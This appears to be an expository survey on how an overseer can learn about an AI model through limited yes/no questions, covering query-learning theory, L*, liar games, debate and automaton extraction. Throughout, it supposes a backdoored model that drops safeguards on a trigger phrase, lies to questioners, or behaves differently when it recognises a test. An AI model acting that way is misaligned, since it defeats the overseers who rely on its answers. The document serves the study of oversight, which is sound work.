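# Limited yes/no questioning of AI models: what an overseer can learn and correct

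## Questioners, answerers and the limits placed on questions

Limited questioning is the problem of finding out what an AI model has learned, or whether one of its claims is true, by asking a small number of simple questions, usually yes/no ones. Overseers face this problem because they can rarely determine what a model knows from its parameters, and because their time and understanding are limited. The theory comes mostly from computational learning theory, in which an algorithm identifies an unknown concept by asking questions about it, and from work on AI debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge.

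Suppose an overseer has reason to think that a model contains a backdoor that makes it drop its safeguards when given one particular phrase, the trigger. She has a list of a million phrases that she knows includes the trigger, and she may ask the model a fixed number of yes/no questions. If she can ask any yes/no question and every answer is true, she needs twenty to be sure of finding the trigger.

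### Counting answers

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the overseer asks T questions according to a plan, which may be adaptive, meaning that each question can depend on earlier answers. Once the plan is set, the answers determine every question, so a complete run is a string of T yeses and noes, and there are 2^T such strings. If two phrases would produce the same string, she cannot tell them apart. Each phrase therefore needs its own string, so she can distinguish at most 2^T phrases. Since 2^19 is 524,288 and 2^20 is 1,048,576, a million phrases need twenty questions.

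Twenty questions are also enough, because she can number the phrases, ask whether the trigger is in the first half-million, and keep halving whatever remains. *Using Quantum Mechanics to Cope with Liars* quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam describing this game with a number between one and a million. Halving is still the best strategy when an opponent picks the item to make the search as long as possible. *Game of Thought* (2026), which studies such a game for language models, notes that even splits at every step minimise the number of questions in the worst case.

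She may need fewer questions on average if she has some idea which phrases are more likely. *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) restates the basic result that the average number of questions is at least the entropy of her probabilities, the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the phrases. For a million equally likely phrases, the entropy is 19.93 bits. If she gives one phrase a probability of one half and spreads the rest evenly over the others, it falls to about 11 bits, and asking about the favourite first brings her average close to that.

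All of this concerns true answers and complete identification. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RE-SEARCH*, prove a version that needs neither. In their game one language model tries to rediscover the core idea of a published paper by putting up to 100 questions to another model that has the paper in front of it. Write S for the hidden thing, P for what the questioner knew beforehand, H for the record of T questions and answers, and A for the set of permitted answers. Then

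I(S; H | P) ≤ T × log₂|A|,

where the left side, the mutual information, measures in bits how much the record reduces the questioner's uncertainty about S. With yes and no as the only answers the right side is T, so an answer is worth at most one bit. Gao and colleagues also allow "unknown", which raises the ceiling to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits per answer, or 158 bits for the whole game.

The proof splits the total into the contributions of the successive rounds. In each round the question adds nothing, because the questioner composed it from what she already had. The answer adds at most its entropy, which is no more than one bit for a variable with two values. The proof doesn't require the answers to be true or the questions to be independent of earlier answers, so the bound also covers adaptive questions and noisy answers. It does assume that the questions carry no outside knowledge of S.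 If a colleague who knows the trigger hints at which phrases to ask about, the overseer has to count that hint separately.

The bound is a ceiling, with no floor under it. A question whose answer the overseer could have predicted yields nothing at all.

### The form of a question and its logical complexity

Twenty questions are enough for the overseer only because she may ask about any set of phrases. *Twenty (simple) questions* points out that the strategy with the fewest questions on average, which Huffman's algorithm produces, may require arbitrarily complex questions. Even its first question is chosen from an exponentially large set. An overseer could hardly ask in practice, for example, "Is the trigger one of the following 500,000 phrases?"

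Suppose the overseer can only type in one phrase at a time and see whether the safeguards drop. Learning theorists call this a membership query. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, worked out the worst case for strings of binary digits, and the same argument applies to phrases. An adversary who has not settled on a trigger can answer "no" to every trial as long as at least two phrases remain. Each "no" removes only one phrase, and any phrase still on the list could be the trigger, so the overseer needs 999,999 trials in the worst case. The argument also applies to equivalence queries, in which the questioner proposes a complete hypothesis and asks whether it is exactly right, provided she can propose only one of the listed possibilities at a time.

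This agrees with the information bound. If all the phrases are equally likely, the first trial has a one-in-a-million chance of a "yes", and the entropy of its answer is about 0.00002 bits. She has used up a whole question and received almost none of the bit that it could have carried. Trials do have one advantage over more ambitious questions, which is that she observes what the model does and need not take its word for anything. (A model that recognises a trial as a trial might still behave differently in use.)

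A short question of a permitted form can also concern infinitely many inputs at once. In *Learning via Queries with Teams and Anomalies*, Gasarch, Kinber and colleagues (1995) study a machine that asks such questions about an unknown function F on the natural numbers. They sort the questions by their quantifiers, the phrases "there is" and "for all". For example, F(n) could be how many minutes late a morning train is on day n, where the days start at 0 and never end.

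- Was the train on time on day 0? In symbols, F(0) = 0. There is no quantifier, and one look at the record settles the matter.
- Is there a day on which the train is on time? In symbols, ∃x F(x) = 0. This is an existential question. If the answer is yes, going through the days in order will eventually confirm it; if the answer is no, the search never stops.
- Does every day have a later day on which the train is on time? In symbols, ∀x ∃y (y > x and F(y) = 0). Here a "there is" stands behind a "for all", and no finite stretch of the record settles the question either way.

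A quantifier block is a run of quantifiers of one kind. "Are there two different days on which the train is on time?" has two quantifiers but only one block. The number of alternating blocks measures a question's logical complexity. Exchanging yes and no turns a question that starts with "for all" into one that starts with "there is". For example, "Is the train late every day?" becomes "Is there a day on which the train is on time?" Gasarch and colleagues use this exchange to let all their questions with quantifiers begin with "there is".

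Each of the three questions about the train gets a one-bit answer, so the same counting bound applies to all three. They differ in what the answerer has to know and in what a questioner could achieve by asking unlimited questions of each kind. Kinber and Zeugmann's *Refined Query Inference* reports an earlier result by Gasarch and Smith that a single machine can learn every computable function if its questions may use quantifiers freely along with symbols for plus and times, but no single machine can if the symbols are plus and "less than" instead. That branch of the theory limits the logical complexity of questions but not their number. Angluin's work instead measures how many questions a learner needs, which depends on the permitted forms.

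### Who answers

The work discussed so far assumes that every answer is true. Under Gasarch and colleagues' definition of success, the machine has to find the right program only when the answerer tells the truth. Angluin's results also depend on truthful answers.

Ulam then asked what happens if the answerer may lie once, and the counting argument extends to this case. With q questions, each phrase has q + 1 possible strings of answers, one without a lie and one for each question where the answerer might lie. No two phrases may share a string, so 1,000,000 × (q + 1) must not exceed 2^q. This fails for q = 24, since 25 million is more than 2^24 (about 16.8 million), but holds for q = 25, since 26 million is less than 2^25 (about 33.6 million). Osthus and Watkinson (2007), in *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie*, give a strategy that succeeds with 25 questions.

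The overseer numbers the phrases in binary and asks for each of the twenty digits in turn. One number, the front-runner, then fits all the answers, and at most twenty others fit all but one. With five questions left, she asks whether the trigger is in a set containing the front-runner and eleven of the others. If the answer is "no", at most sixteen candidates remain. Whichever of them is the trigger, the lie has already been told, so four true answers are enough to find it. If the answer is "yes", she keeps the front-runner and the eleven others and repeats the step with a smaller set. This method takes at most 25 questions, while asking everything twice, and a third time at the first disagreement, could take 41.

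Allowing for more lies takes more questions, though not dramatically more. According to *Sequence prediction under a lying oracle* (2026), up to k lies add on the order of k × log log(1/μ) questions, where μ is the probability of the hidden item. For one phrase in a million, the double logarithm is about 4.3, which is consistent with the five extra questions above. Errors may also be random rather than deliberate. For that case, *Privacy-Resolution Tradeoff for Adaptive Noisy Twenty Questions Estimation* (2026) notes that questioners who adapt to earlier answers generally do better than those who submit all their questions at once.

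These figures depend on a known limit to the lying, and an overseer has no obvious way to impose one on a model. If the model can lie without limit, it can give any sequence of answers regardless of the trigger, so she can't be certain of anything about the trigger, however many questions she asks.

Debate replaces the single answerer with two opposed ones. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two competing models that help a human judge verify a complex computation. The judge need not trust either model, but she relies on the honest one being able to find and expose the other's false statements.

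Learning theorists call the questioner the learner and the answerer the teacher, a paradigm that Kinber and Zeugmann credit to Angluin. Angluin had in mind expert systems, in which a program questions a human specialist. In oversight the human asks and the program answers, so the overseer is the learner and the model is the teacher. This mapping is an interpretation that the learning theorists do not propose, and not all of their results carry over equally well. If 999,999 trials are necessary with a perfectly truthful teacher, they are also necessary with a model that might lie, since that model might instead tell the truth. A theorem that some number of questions is sufficient does not help the overseer until there are grounds for believing the answers.

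### Measuring what the parties can compute

Work on debate also limits what the judge and the debaters can compute. It states these limits using complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them as the input grows. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. Polynomial time is the usual formal standard for "feasible". A circuit is a network of logic gates that computes an output from a fixed number of input bits, and its size is the number of gates.

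NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Finding the proof may be much harder than checking it, but nobody has shown that it ever must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists the separation of P (the problems solvable in polynomial time) from NP as an important open problem. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. NEXP is defined like NP, except that the proof and the time for checking it may grow exponentially with the input.

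Bounded quantifier blocks also describe NP and PSPACE. An NP problem has one block, as in "there is a short proof that passes the check". PSPACE allows the number of alternating blocks to grow with the input, as in "there is a move such that for every reply there is a further move", which is why it appears in the analysis of games and debates.

An oracle is a black box that answers questions of one specified kind in a single step. Angluin's teacher is a set of oracles. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) models the human in a debate as an oracle. Each call to the oracle stands for one judgment by a person, and a good protocol makes few calls.

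### Identifying and deciding

The overseer with her million phrases wanted to identify the trigger. Often she would settle for less, such as knowing whether the model has a trigger at all. That is a decision problem, meaning that its answer is yes or no, and the counting bound requires only one question. One question is enough if she can ask "is there a trigger on this list?" and trust the answer. If she can only try phrases, she may need a million trials, one more than for identification, because she can no longer assume that the last untried phrase is the trigger.

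With two debaters, a judge can need far fewer bits to decide a question about an input than to identify the input. An input of n bits has 2^n possible values, so identifying it takes n yes/no answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that, for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, a judge can reach the correct decision by inspecting a number of bits that grows only with log n. For an input of a million bits, identification takes a million answers, while the judge needs to inspect some constant multiple of twenty bits. If the decision depends on every bit of the input, the judge must inspect at least on the order of log n bits.

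## Identifying a hidden concept by membership and equivalence questions

In Angluin's 1988 framework, the questioner knows a list of hypotheses, each a set of items. One of these sets is the hidden concept, or target. The answerer always tells the truth, and the questioner succeeds if she eventually stops and names the target exactly.

Suppose the items are messages and the target is the set of messages that a content filter blocks. Angluin's six types of question then look like this, where L is a set that the questioner describes:

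- Membership: does the filter block this particular message?
- Equivalence: does it block exactly the messages in L?
- Subset: does it block every message in L?
- Superset: does L contain every message that it blocks?
- Disjointness: does it let through every message in L?
- Exhaustiveness: does it block every message outside L?

All of these except membership have a full and a restricted form. If the answer is "no", the full form also returns a counterexample, such as a message in L that gets through, while the restricted form returns only the "no". The questioner cannot choose the counterexample, so her method has to work with whichever one she receives. For most of her results, Angluin also requires L to be one of the hypotheses on the list, and this requirement matters a great deal.

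### One hidden string

Suppose the target is a single string of n binary digits, so there are 2^n hypotheses, one for each string. As with the trigger phrase, a questioner who can ask any yes/no question needs n questions, while one limited to membership queries may need 2^n − 1. For n = 20, that is 20 questions compared with 1,048,575.

The adversary from the trigger search can also handle subset queries, disjointness queries and the full form of equivalence queries. He answers "no" to every equivalence or subset query and "yes" to every disjointness query. Every set on the list contains just one string, so each query concerns a single string x, and the counterexample given with a "no" is x itself. The questioner therefore learns only that x is not the target.

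A superset query finds the hidden string in a single question. If she asks whether {x} contains the whole target and the answer is "no", the counterexample must be the target's only member. This doesn't violate the counting bound, because the counterexample is a string of twenty digits and carries twenty bits. But participants in a 1987 seminar at Santa Cruz constructed a list of N concepts, the "double sunflower", for which a questioner still needs N − 1 questions, even with all six query types and full counterexamples.

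Membership queries can also be efficient if one query can test many possibilities at once. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) gives the example of wartime syphilis testing in the United States, where a laboratory could mix blood samples and learn from one test whether anyone in the group was infected. If 10 of 100,000 soldiers are infected, repeatedly halving the groups finds each of them in at most 17 tests, or 170 in all. An overseer could search for a trigger phrase the same way if the trigger still worked in the middle of a long prompt. She would paste half the candidate phrases into one prompt and check whether the safeguards fail.

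### Halving and counterexamples

Equivalence queries can also halve the set of remaining hypotheses. The questioner proposes the set of all items that belong to more than half of them. If the answer is "no", at least half of the remaining hypotheses are wrong about the counterexample, so she rules them out. With N hypotheses, she needs at most log₂ N queries.

However, the majority set may not be on the list. In the hidden-string example, each string belongs to just one hypothesis, so the majority set is empty as long as at least two hypotheses remain. Proposing the empty set would force the answerer to return the hidden string as a counterexample. But Angluin's usual rule allows only proposals from the list, so the learner is back to 1,048,575 queries. Even where the rule allows any set, taking the vote directly means keeping track of every remaining hypothesis, which Angluin calls infeasible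 for most domains.

Membership and equivalence queries work well together. Suppose the filter looks for 40 keywords and blocks a message if it contains all the words of at least one of 21 forbidden combinations. The questioner first proposes that the filter blocks nothing, and receives a blocked message as a counterexample. She deletes its keywords one at a time and makes a membership query after each deletion. If the filter still blocks the message, she leaves the word out; otherwise she puts it back. The remaining keywords form a forbidden combination, which she adds to her hypothesis. She then proposes the revised hypothesis and repeats the process with any new counterexample. By Angluin's bound for rules of this form, she needs at most 22 equivalence queries and 840 membership queries.

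Without counterexamples, the questioner might need 1,048,575 questions. In Angluin's hard case, she knows that the 40 keywords form 20 pairs and that each pair is a forbidden combination. The one remaining forbidden combination contains one word from each pair, so there are 2^20 (1,048,576) candidates for it. She learns nothing from a message that contains a complete pair, since the filter blocks it anyway, and she can test at most one candidate with any other message.

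### Learning a finite automaton

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. Angluin's L* algorithm, introduced in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), identifies any such machine using membership and full equivalence queries.

A lock opens only if someone enters exactly 10. The smallest automaton for it has four states: nothing entered, 1 entered, open, and failed. The questioner doesn't know this. She can enter any string and see whether the lock is open at the end, or she can propose an automaton.

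She keeps her results in an observation table. Each row stands for a string entered so far, each column stands for an ending added to it, and each cell records whether the lock is then open. The University of Oxford's *DFA learning* calls the row strings access words and the endings test words. If two strings have different rows, some ending leaves the lock open after one string but not the other, so the two strings must lead to different states.

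At first the table has one row and one column, both for the empty string, and its only entry is "no". She also tries the one-symbol extensions, 0 and 1, and the lock stays shut both times. The table is now closed, meaning every extension has the same row as some state already in the table. It describes a one-state automaton that never opens. She proposes this automaton and receives the counterexample 10.

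Her automaton treated 1 like the empty string, but adding 0 opens the lock after 1 and not after the empty string. She therefore adds a column for the ending 0. The row for 1 now differs from the row for the empty string, so 1 becomes a state. Its extension 10, which opens the lock, also becomes a state. All the other extensions match the empty string, and the table is closed again with three states. In this automaton, a wrong entry leads back to the start, so it accepts strings such as 010, which the real lock rejects.

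The counterexample 010 shows that 0 and the empty string are different states as well, since the ending 10 opens the lock after one and not after the other. A column for this ending gives the fourth state:

| Entered so far | No ending | Ending 0 | Ending 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | no | yes |
| 1 | no | yes | no |
| 10 | yes | no | no |
| 0 | no | no | no |

Every remaining extension has the same row as 0. She proposes the automaton, and the answer is "yes". She has made three equivalence queries and knows the lock's response to 19 strings.

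The procedure must end, because each failed proposal adds at least one state and the table cannot have more states than the smallest correct automaton. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) gives the running time as polynomial in the size of that automaton and the total length of the counterexamples.

A lock with an n-digit code needs n + 2 states, so a 20-digit lock has 22. The algorithm finds the lock with at most 22 equivalence queries and a table of at most 45 rows and 22 columns, plus a few trials to find each new ending. Using membership queries alone would take 1,048,575 queries in the worst case, because the code is a hidden string and the adversary can answer as before.

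The difference comes from the first counterexample. The only counterexample to "this lock never opens" is the code that opens it, so whoever answers the equivalence query has done the exponential part of the search. An overseer's version of this query is "show me an input on which the model behaves differently from my description of it". If she could rely on a correct answer, she would hardly need the rest of the algorithm to find a backdoor.

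### Replacing the equivalence query with random samples

Angluin doubts that a human expert could answer equivalence queries correctly, and suggests testing the hypothesis on random items instead. The questioner draws items from some probability distribution, learns for each whether it belongs to the target, and compares this with her hypothesis. Any disagreement serves as a counterexample. If there is none, she treats the answer as "yes". In place of the i-th equivalence query she draws

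q_i = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

items, rounded up. A hypothesis that is wrong with probability ε or more on each draw survives all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^q_i, which is at most δ/2^i. Added up over all i, the chance of ever accepting such a hypothesis is at most δ. With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, the first test takes 369 draws and the tenth takes 993.

Her answer is "probably approximately correct". With probability at least 1 − δ, her final hypothesis is wrong on less than a fraction ε of the inputs, weighted by how often the sampling distribution produces them. Suppose she tests "this lock never opens" on random 20-digit binary strings. The 369 draws have about a 0.035% chance of including the code, so the hypothesis almost certainly passes. The guarantee still holds because the hypothesis is wrong on fewer than one string in a million.

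Angluin shows that for hidden strings, the number of samples needed grows only linearly with n. The growth is no longer exponential because the questioner doesn't have to find the string. This kind of guarantee is therefore useless for finding a rare trigger unless the overseer can sample from a distribution in which the trigger is common.

### What determines the number of questions

Chase and Freitag (2019), in *Bounds in Query Learning*, relate the number of equivalence queries to two quantities. One is the Littlestone dimension d, which measures how complex the list of concepts is. It is the largest number of counterexamples an adversary can force on a questioner who plays optimally and may propose any set.

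The consistency dimension c measures how badly the set of permitted proposals fits the list. It is the smallest number such that, for every set that is not a permitted proposal, there are c items for which no concept on the list matches the set's classification of all c items. In the worst case, the number of equivalence queries is at least d + 1 and at least c. If c is greater than 1, it is at most c^d.

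For the hidden string of 20 digits, d is 1, because a counterexample to the empty set reveals the string. If she may propose only sets on the list, c is 1,048,576, because the empty set is then forbidden and one must check every string to see that this set contradicts all the hypotheses. The upper and lower bounds are both 1,048,576 queries, one more than Angluin's figure because Chase and Freitag also count the final, correct proposal. If she may also propose the empty set, c and the number of queries both drop to 2.

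Chase and Freitag also study equivalence and membership queries together. Polynomially many queries suffice exactly when both dimensions grow at most polynomially, and their algorithm needs only polynomially many whenever any algorithm does. For finite automata, their query bound doesn't depend on the length of the counterexamples. These results concern only the number of queries, so it remains open how much computation the questioner needs to choose them.

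### A helpful teacher and a bare oracle

So far the questioner has decided what to ask, but the answerer might instead choose what to show her. *Teachers, Learners and Oracles* (Beros and de la Higuera, 2015) compares a membership oracle with a teacher that reads through the elements of the target and passes on a selection. The comparison counts only the learner's computation. The teacher doesn't change what is learnable in principle, since the learner could simulate it, but it can greatly change how much computation the learner needs.

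A learner can identify some families of sets in polynomial time with a teacher but not with an oracle. In one such family, each set encodes its own index number in several pieces, most of them at numbers too large for the learner to reach in time. The teacher collects the pieces, works out the index n, and repeats one element n times. The learner only counts the repetitions. This counts as teaching under the definition, but the teacher has solved the problem and sent the solution in code, and the learner has no independent evidence that it is right.

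The membership oracle is better than the teacher for another family, which contains long chains of sets, each included in the next. The teacher can show only elements that belong to the target, so it can never show that an element lies outside it. The learner may therefore have to revise her hypothesis at every link of the chain, and the chains are too long for the number of revisions to stay within any polynomial limit. With a membership oracle, she can ask about elements further up the chain and find where the target ends. A model that picks truthful examples of its own behaviour would have the same limitation as this teacher, so an overseer would need to run her own trials to establish what the model does not do.

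### Trained networks as answerers

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applied L* to recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and update an internal vector. The networks classified strings as acceptable or not, so Weiss and colleagues answered each membership query by running the network on the string.

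They approximated equivalence queries by grouping the network's internal vectors into a small number of regions, which gave a second, rough automaton, and comparing it with the one L* proposed. If the two disagreed on a string, they ran the network on it. Either the proposal was wrong and the string was a counterexample, or the grouping was too coarse and they split a region. So every counterexample is real, but agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network. The method also requires reading the network's internal state, which an overseer with only question-and-answer access cannot do.

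On seven small standard languages, the method recovered the right automaton in under two seconds each. In 36 of 54 further experiments with random automata, it extracted exactly the language on which Weiss and colleagues had trained the network. They also trained two networks on strings with balanced parentheses and compared their search for counterexamples with random sampling, allowing 400 seconds for each extraction. For one network, random sampling produced an automaton that handled parentheses nested two deep and agreed with the network on 87.12% of the training strings. Their search produced one that handled parentheses nested eight deep and agreed on 99.98%. It also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although the network had made no mistakes on its roughly 44,600 training strings.

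Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, scored perfectly on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds the search found that it wrongly accepted "25.net", while random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. But the extraction failed. After 178 seconds L* produced an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned.

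Recent work on language models replaces the automaton with a different simple structure. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) build a table whose rows are beginnings of texts and whose columns are continuations. It resembles Angluin's observation table, but its cells contain logits, the scores from which a model computes the probability of each next token (a word or part of a word). They find that the table has approximately low rank, meaning that weighted sums of a few rows approximate all the others. They were also able to generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

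*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) turns this into a learning algorithm. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) had already given one for models whose probabilities, rather than logits, have low rank. In the new algorithm, the learner can query any text and receives the log-probability of every possible next token, which is far more information than a yes or no. The learner picks a set of basis rows and a few continuations, expresses other rows in terms of the basis, and checks the result on fresh continuations sampled from the model. A continuation on which the check fails becomes a new column, as a counterexample does in L*. If the rank is d, this can happen only about d times, up to logarithmic factors, at each position in the text.

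The theorem guarantees a good copy in polynomial time if the error of the best rank-d approximation falls like 1/d^C for some sufficiently large constant C. When Golowich and colleagues measured a small open model, OLMo2-1b, on 4,000 beginnings and continuations, the error fell roughly like 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes about a thousand times the rank. So the theorem describes the right kind of structure but doesn't yet cover the model they measured. A simplified version of the algorithm, run on the tiny model TinyStories-8M with rank 4,000, produced readable but odd stories, such as one in which a baby bear "soundly looked down the newspaper".

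The theorem measures closeness on the texts that the model itself tends to produce. A copy can be very close by this measure and still fail to reproduce what the model does after a trigger phrase that the model would almost never write, as with the lock and the random samples.

*CEDAR* (2026) uses a language model to answer membership queries about something other than itself. The hidden concept is a skill for an agent acting in an environment, represented as an automaton over events. Because some of the model's answers will be wrong, the learning procedure reconciles repeated and inconsistent ones. Execution replaces the equivalence query: the agent follows a shortest path through the current automaton to an accepting state. If it reaches that state without achieving the goal, or runs out of paths, the record of the attempt becomes a counterexample. Learning stops when an execution succeeds,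 so errors can remain in parts of the automaton that the agent never entered.

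## Finding a program through questions in a fixed logical language

Angluin's questioner eventually stops and names the target. That is often impossible when the target is a function on all the natural numbers, because the next value might always contradict the questioner's guess. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proposed a weaker standard called identification in the limit. The values F(0), F(1), F(2), … of an unknown computable function arrive one at a time, and from time to time the learner outputs a program as its guess. The learner succeeds if its guesses eventually stop changing and the last one computes F, whether or not it knows that this has happened.

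Let F(n) again be the number of minutes by which the morning train is late on day n. Suppose the train is 3 minutes late on days 0 to 3 and on time ever after. A learner that first guesses "always 3 minutes late" has to withdraw the guess on day 4. If it then guesses "3 minutes late up to day 3, then on time", it has reached a correct program with one mind change. Suppose instead that the train is 3 minutes late every day except day 100, when it is on time. A learner that guesses "always 3 minutes late" and never revises ends with a program that has one anomaly. A program that gave the right delay on every other day but ran forever on input 100 would also have one anomaly.

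A learner can easily meet Gold's standard if an algorithm can list programs for all the functions in question and every program on the list halts on every input. The learner guesses the first program on the list that agrees with all the values seen so far. The data eventually rule out every wrong program listed before the first correct one, so the learner reaches that program and never has to abandon it.

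No learner can do this for all computable functions, even if the only values are 0 and 1. Suppose one could. Whatever values it has seen so far, it must learn both the function that continues with 0s forever and the function that continues with 1s forever. These need different programs, so at least one of the two continuations eventually makes the learner change its guess. An adversary can simulate the learner, search for a continuation that has this effect, use those values, and repeat. The resulting function is computable because the adversary follows an algorithm, but the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on a program for it.

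### Questions about the whole function

In *Learning via Queries* (Gasarch and Smith, 1988; longer version 1992), the learner asks questions about the function instead of waiting for its values. The learner, called a query inference machine, takes the string of yes/no answers it has received so far and outputs its next question, along with a guess at a program if it has one. It receives no other data, though it can always ask about a value, as in "Is F(17) = 3?" The answers are always true, and the learner again succeeds if it settles on a correct program.

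The machine has to phrase its questions in a fixed language. Every such language has "and", "not", "equals", the quantifiers, names for the numbers, and the symbol F. The languages differ in what else they contain:

| Added symbol | A question that uses it |
|---|---|
| none | Is the train equally late on two different days? |
| successor (the next number) | Is the train on time after every day with a 5-minute delay? |
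| order (<) | Is the train on time from some day onwards? |
| plus | Is the train on time on every even-numbered day? |
| times | Is the train on time on every day whose number is a perfect square? |

Stephan (1995), in *Learning via Queries and Oracles*, points out that successor is definable from order, since y is the successor of x if x < y and no number lies between them. Order is definable from plus, since x < y if there is a z with y = x + z + 1. Each definition adds a quantifier, which matters when questions may have only one quantifier block.

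The papers use classes such as Q₂EX₁[<] to describe what is learnable. A set of functions belongs to this class if a single machine can learn every function in the set while changing its mind at most once and asking questions that have at most two quantifier blocks and may use the order symbol. EX is short for "explains". If EX has no subscript, the machine may change its mind any finite number of times, and if Q has no subscript, the questions may have any number of blocks. A superscript on EX gives the number of anomalies allowed in the final program. EX without a Q means that the learner is passive and only receives values.

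Questions without quantifiers give no advantage over passive learning. A passive learner can answer such a question by waiting for the values it mentions. Conversely, a query machine can find F(0) by asking "Is F(0) = 0?", "Is F(0) = 1?" and so on until it gets a "yes". Gasarch and colleagues note that the two methods are equivalent for every limit on mind changes and anomalies.

### What quantifiers add to the data

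A single quantifier can avoid the need for any number of mind changes. Gasarch and colleagues show this with step functions, which start at 0 and rise by one at finitely many points. Suppose the train is on time until day 9, one minute late from day 10, and two minutes late from day 50 onwards. The machine asks whether the train is on time every day. The answer is "no", so it goes through the days until it finds the first late one, day 10. It then asks whether the train is one minute late on every day from day 10. The answer is "no", so it searches again and finds day 50. When it asks whether the train is two minutes late on every day from day 50, the answer is "yes", and it outputs its first and only guess. The machine doesn't need the order symbol, because it can express "from day 10" by excluding days 0 to 9 by name.

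A passive learner can't tell whether the current delay is final. If the learner may change its mind at most c times, an adversary can keep the delay constant until the learner guesses that it will stay constant, then raise it, and do this c + 1 times. Tolerating anomalies doesn't help, because two step functions that end at different levels differ on infinitely many days.

A learner that asks questions can also learn sets of functions that a passive learner could not learn with any number of mind changes. Kinber and Zeugmann give a set that combines two kinds of function. For the first kind, F(0) is the number of a program that computes F. Functions of the second kind are 0 from some point on. The machine asks for F(0) and outputs it as its first guess. It then asks whether F is 0 from 0 on, from 1 on, from 2 on, and so on. If an answer is "yes", it asks for the finitely many earlier values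 and outputs a program with those values built in. If every answer is "no", F must be of the first kind, so the first guess was right. The machine needs one quantifier and at most one mind change.

No passive learner can learn this combined set. The Latvian computer scientist Janis Barzdin had already proved this even under a more lenient standard that lets the learner change its guess forever, as long as all but finitely many of its guesses are programs that compute F.

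The number of quantifiers within a block also matters. For every k, Gasarch and colleagues construct a set that a machine can learn with k + 1 existential quantifiers and one guess. With only k existential quantifiers, no machine can learn the set within any fixed number of mind changes, even if its questions may use plus and order. The construction relies on the question "Is there a delay that occurs on at least k + 1 different days?", which k existential quantifiers cannot express.

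The proof counts the days that a question can compare at once. Suppose a question has k variables and looks up F at g positions, given by formulas such as 2x + y. Modulo n, the variables have n^k combinations of values. Each combination reaches at most g positions, and so at most g^(k+1) ordered lists of k + 1 positions. But there are n^(k+1) such lists modulo n. If n is greater than g^(k+1), at least one list is therefore out of reach, whatever values the variables take. An adversary can give those k + 1 days the same delay without affecting the answer. (Formulas that contain F itself, such as F(F(x)), need a separate argument.)

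### Which languages are enough for every computable function

As noted earlier, no machine can learn all computable functions by asking questions in the language with plus and order, so existential questions in that language are not enough either. Gasarch, Pleszkoch and Solovay (1992) proved this in *Learning via queries in [+, <]*, using a new result about Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the natural numbers with addition. They also showed that a machine asking such questions cannot, within a fixed number of mind changes, learn all primitive recursive functions, which are those a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start. A passive learner with unlimited mind changes can learn these functions from a list.

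The main idea is to hide information where these questions can't detect it. A question contains a fixed number of plus signs, so it can multiply a variable only by fixed constants, for example by writing 5x as x + x + x + x + x. Suppose a function is almost always 0, with infinitely many 1s that are extremely far apart and lie at positions divisible by very large factorials. Then any given question can't distinguish the late 1s from one another. Stephan restates the precise result that, if a function is sparse enough in this sense, an algorithm can compute the answer to any question with plus from finitely many initial values.

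The impossibility then follows from the one for passive learners. Let g be any computable function with values 0 and 1. Stephan defines positions a₀ = 0 and aₙ₊₁ = k(aₙ)!, where k is a suitable fast-growing function. He then spreads the values of g over a new function f:

- f(a₂ₘ) = g(m),
- f(a₂ₘ₊₁) = 1,
- f(x) = 0 everywhere else.

No query machine can learn every such f. If one could, a passive learner could learn every computable function g with values 0 and 1, which is impossible. The learner would construct f as it read the values of g, work out the answers to the machine's questions, and turn the resulting program for f into one for g.

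Gasarch and Hird's *Automata Techniques for Query Inference Machines* gives a simpler proof that also covers other languages. They consider computable sets of numbers, which are equivalent to functions with values 0 and 1, and start with questions that use successor and order and may also quantify over sets. Finite automata that read infinite strings can represent these questions, so it is possible to compute whether uncountably many sets are consistent with a given series of answers. An adversary can then always choose an answer that leaves uncountably many sets, so the questioner never narrows them down to one.

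Gasarch and Hird obtain the earlier result by translating questions with plus and order into this language. They also prove a new result, that a learner asking such questions still cannot learn all computable sets if the language can test whether a number is a power of some fixed number, such as 2.

Gasarch and Hird report that Gasarch and Smith showed that a single machine can learn every computable set when its questions can use addition and multiplication. It can do this with a single guess if questions may have two quantifier blocks, or with finitely many mind changes if they may have only one.

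The reason comes from work on Hilbert's tenth problem. As Poonen explains, Hilbert asked for an algorithm that decides whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, showed that no such algorithm exists. In *Hilbert's Tenth Problem*, Lai emphasises a stronger conclusion of the proof, that polynomial equations can simulate all computations. For any program, input and output, there is an equation that has an integer solution exactly when the program halts on that input with that output. A question with plus and times can express whether such an equation has a solution, so an overseer can use it to ask about halting.

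A machine can therefore go through all programs e = 0, 1, 2, … and ask whether, for every x, there is a solution to the equation for "program e halts on x with output F(x)". This question has two blocks, a "for all" followed by a "there is". The first "yes" identifies a correct program, which the machine outputs as its only guess.

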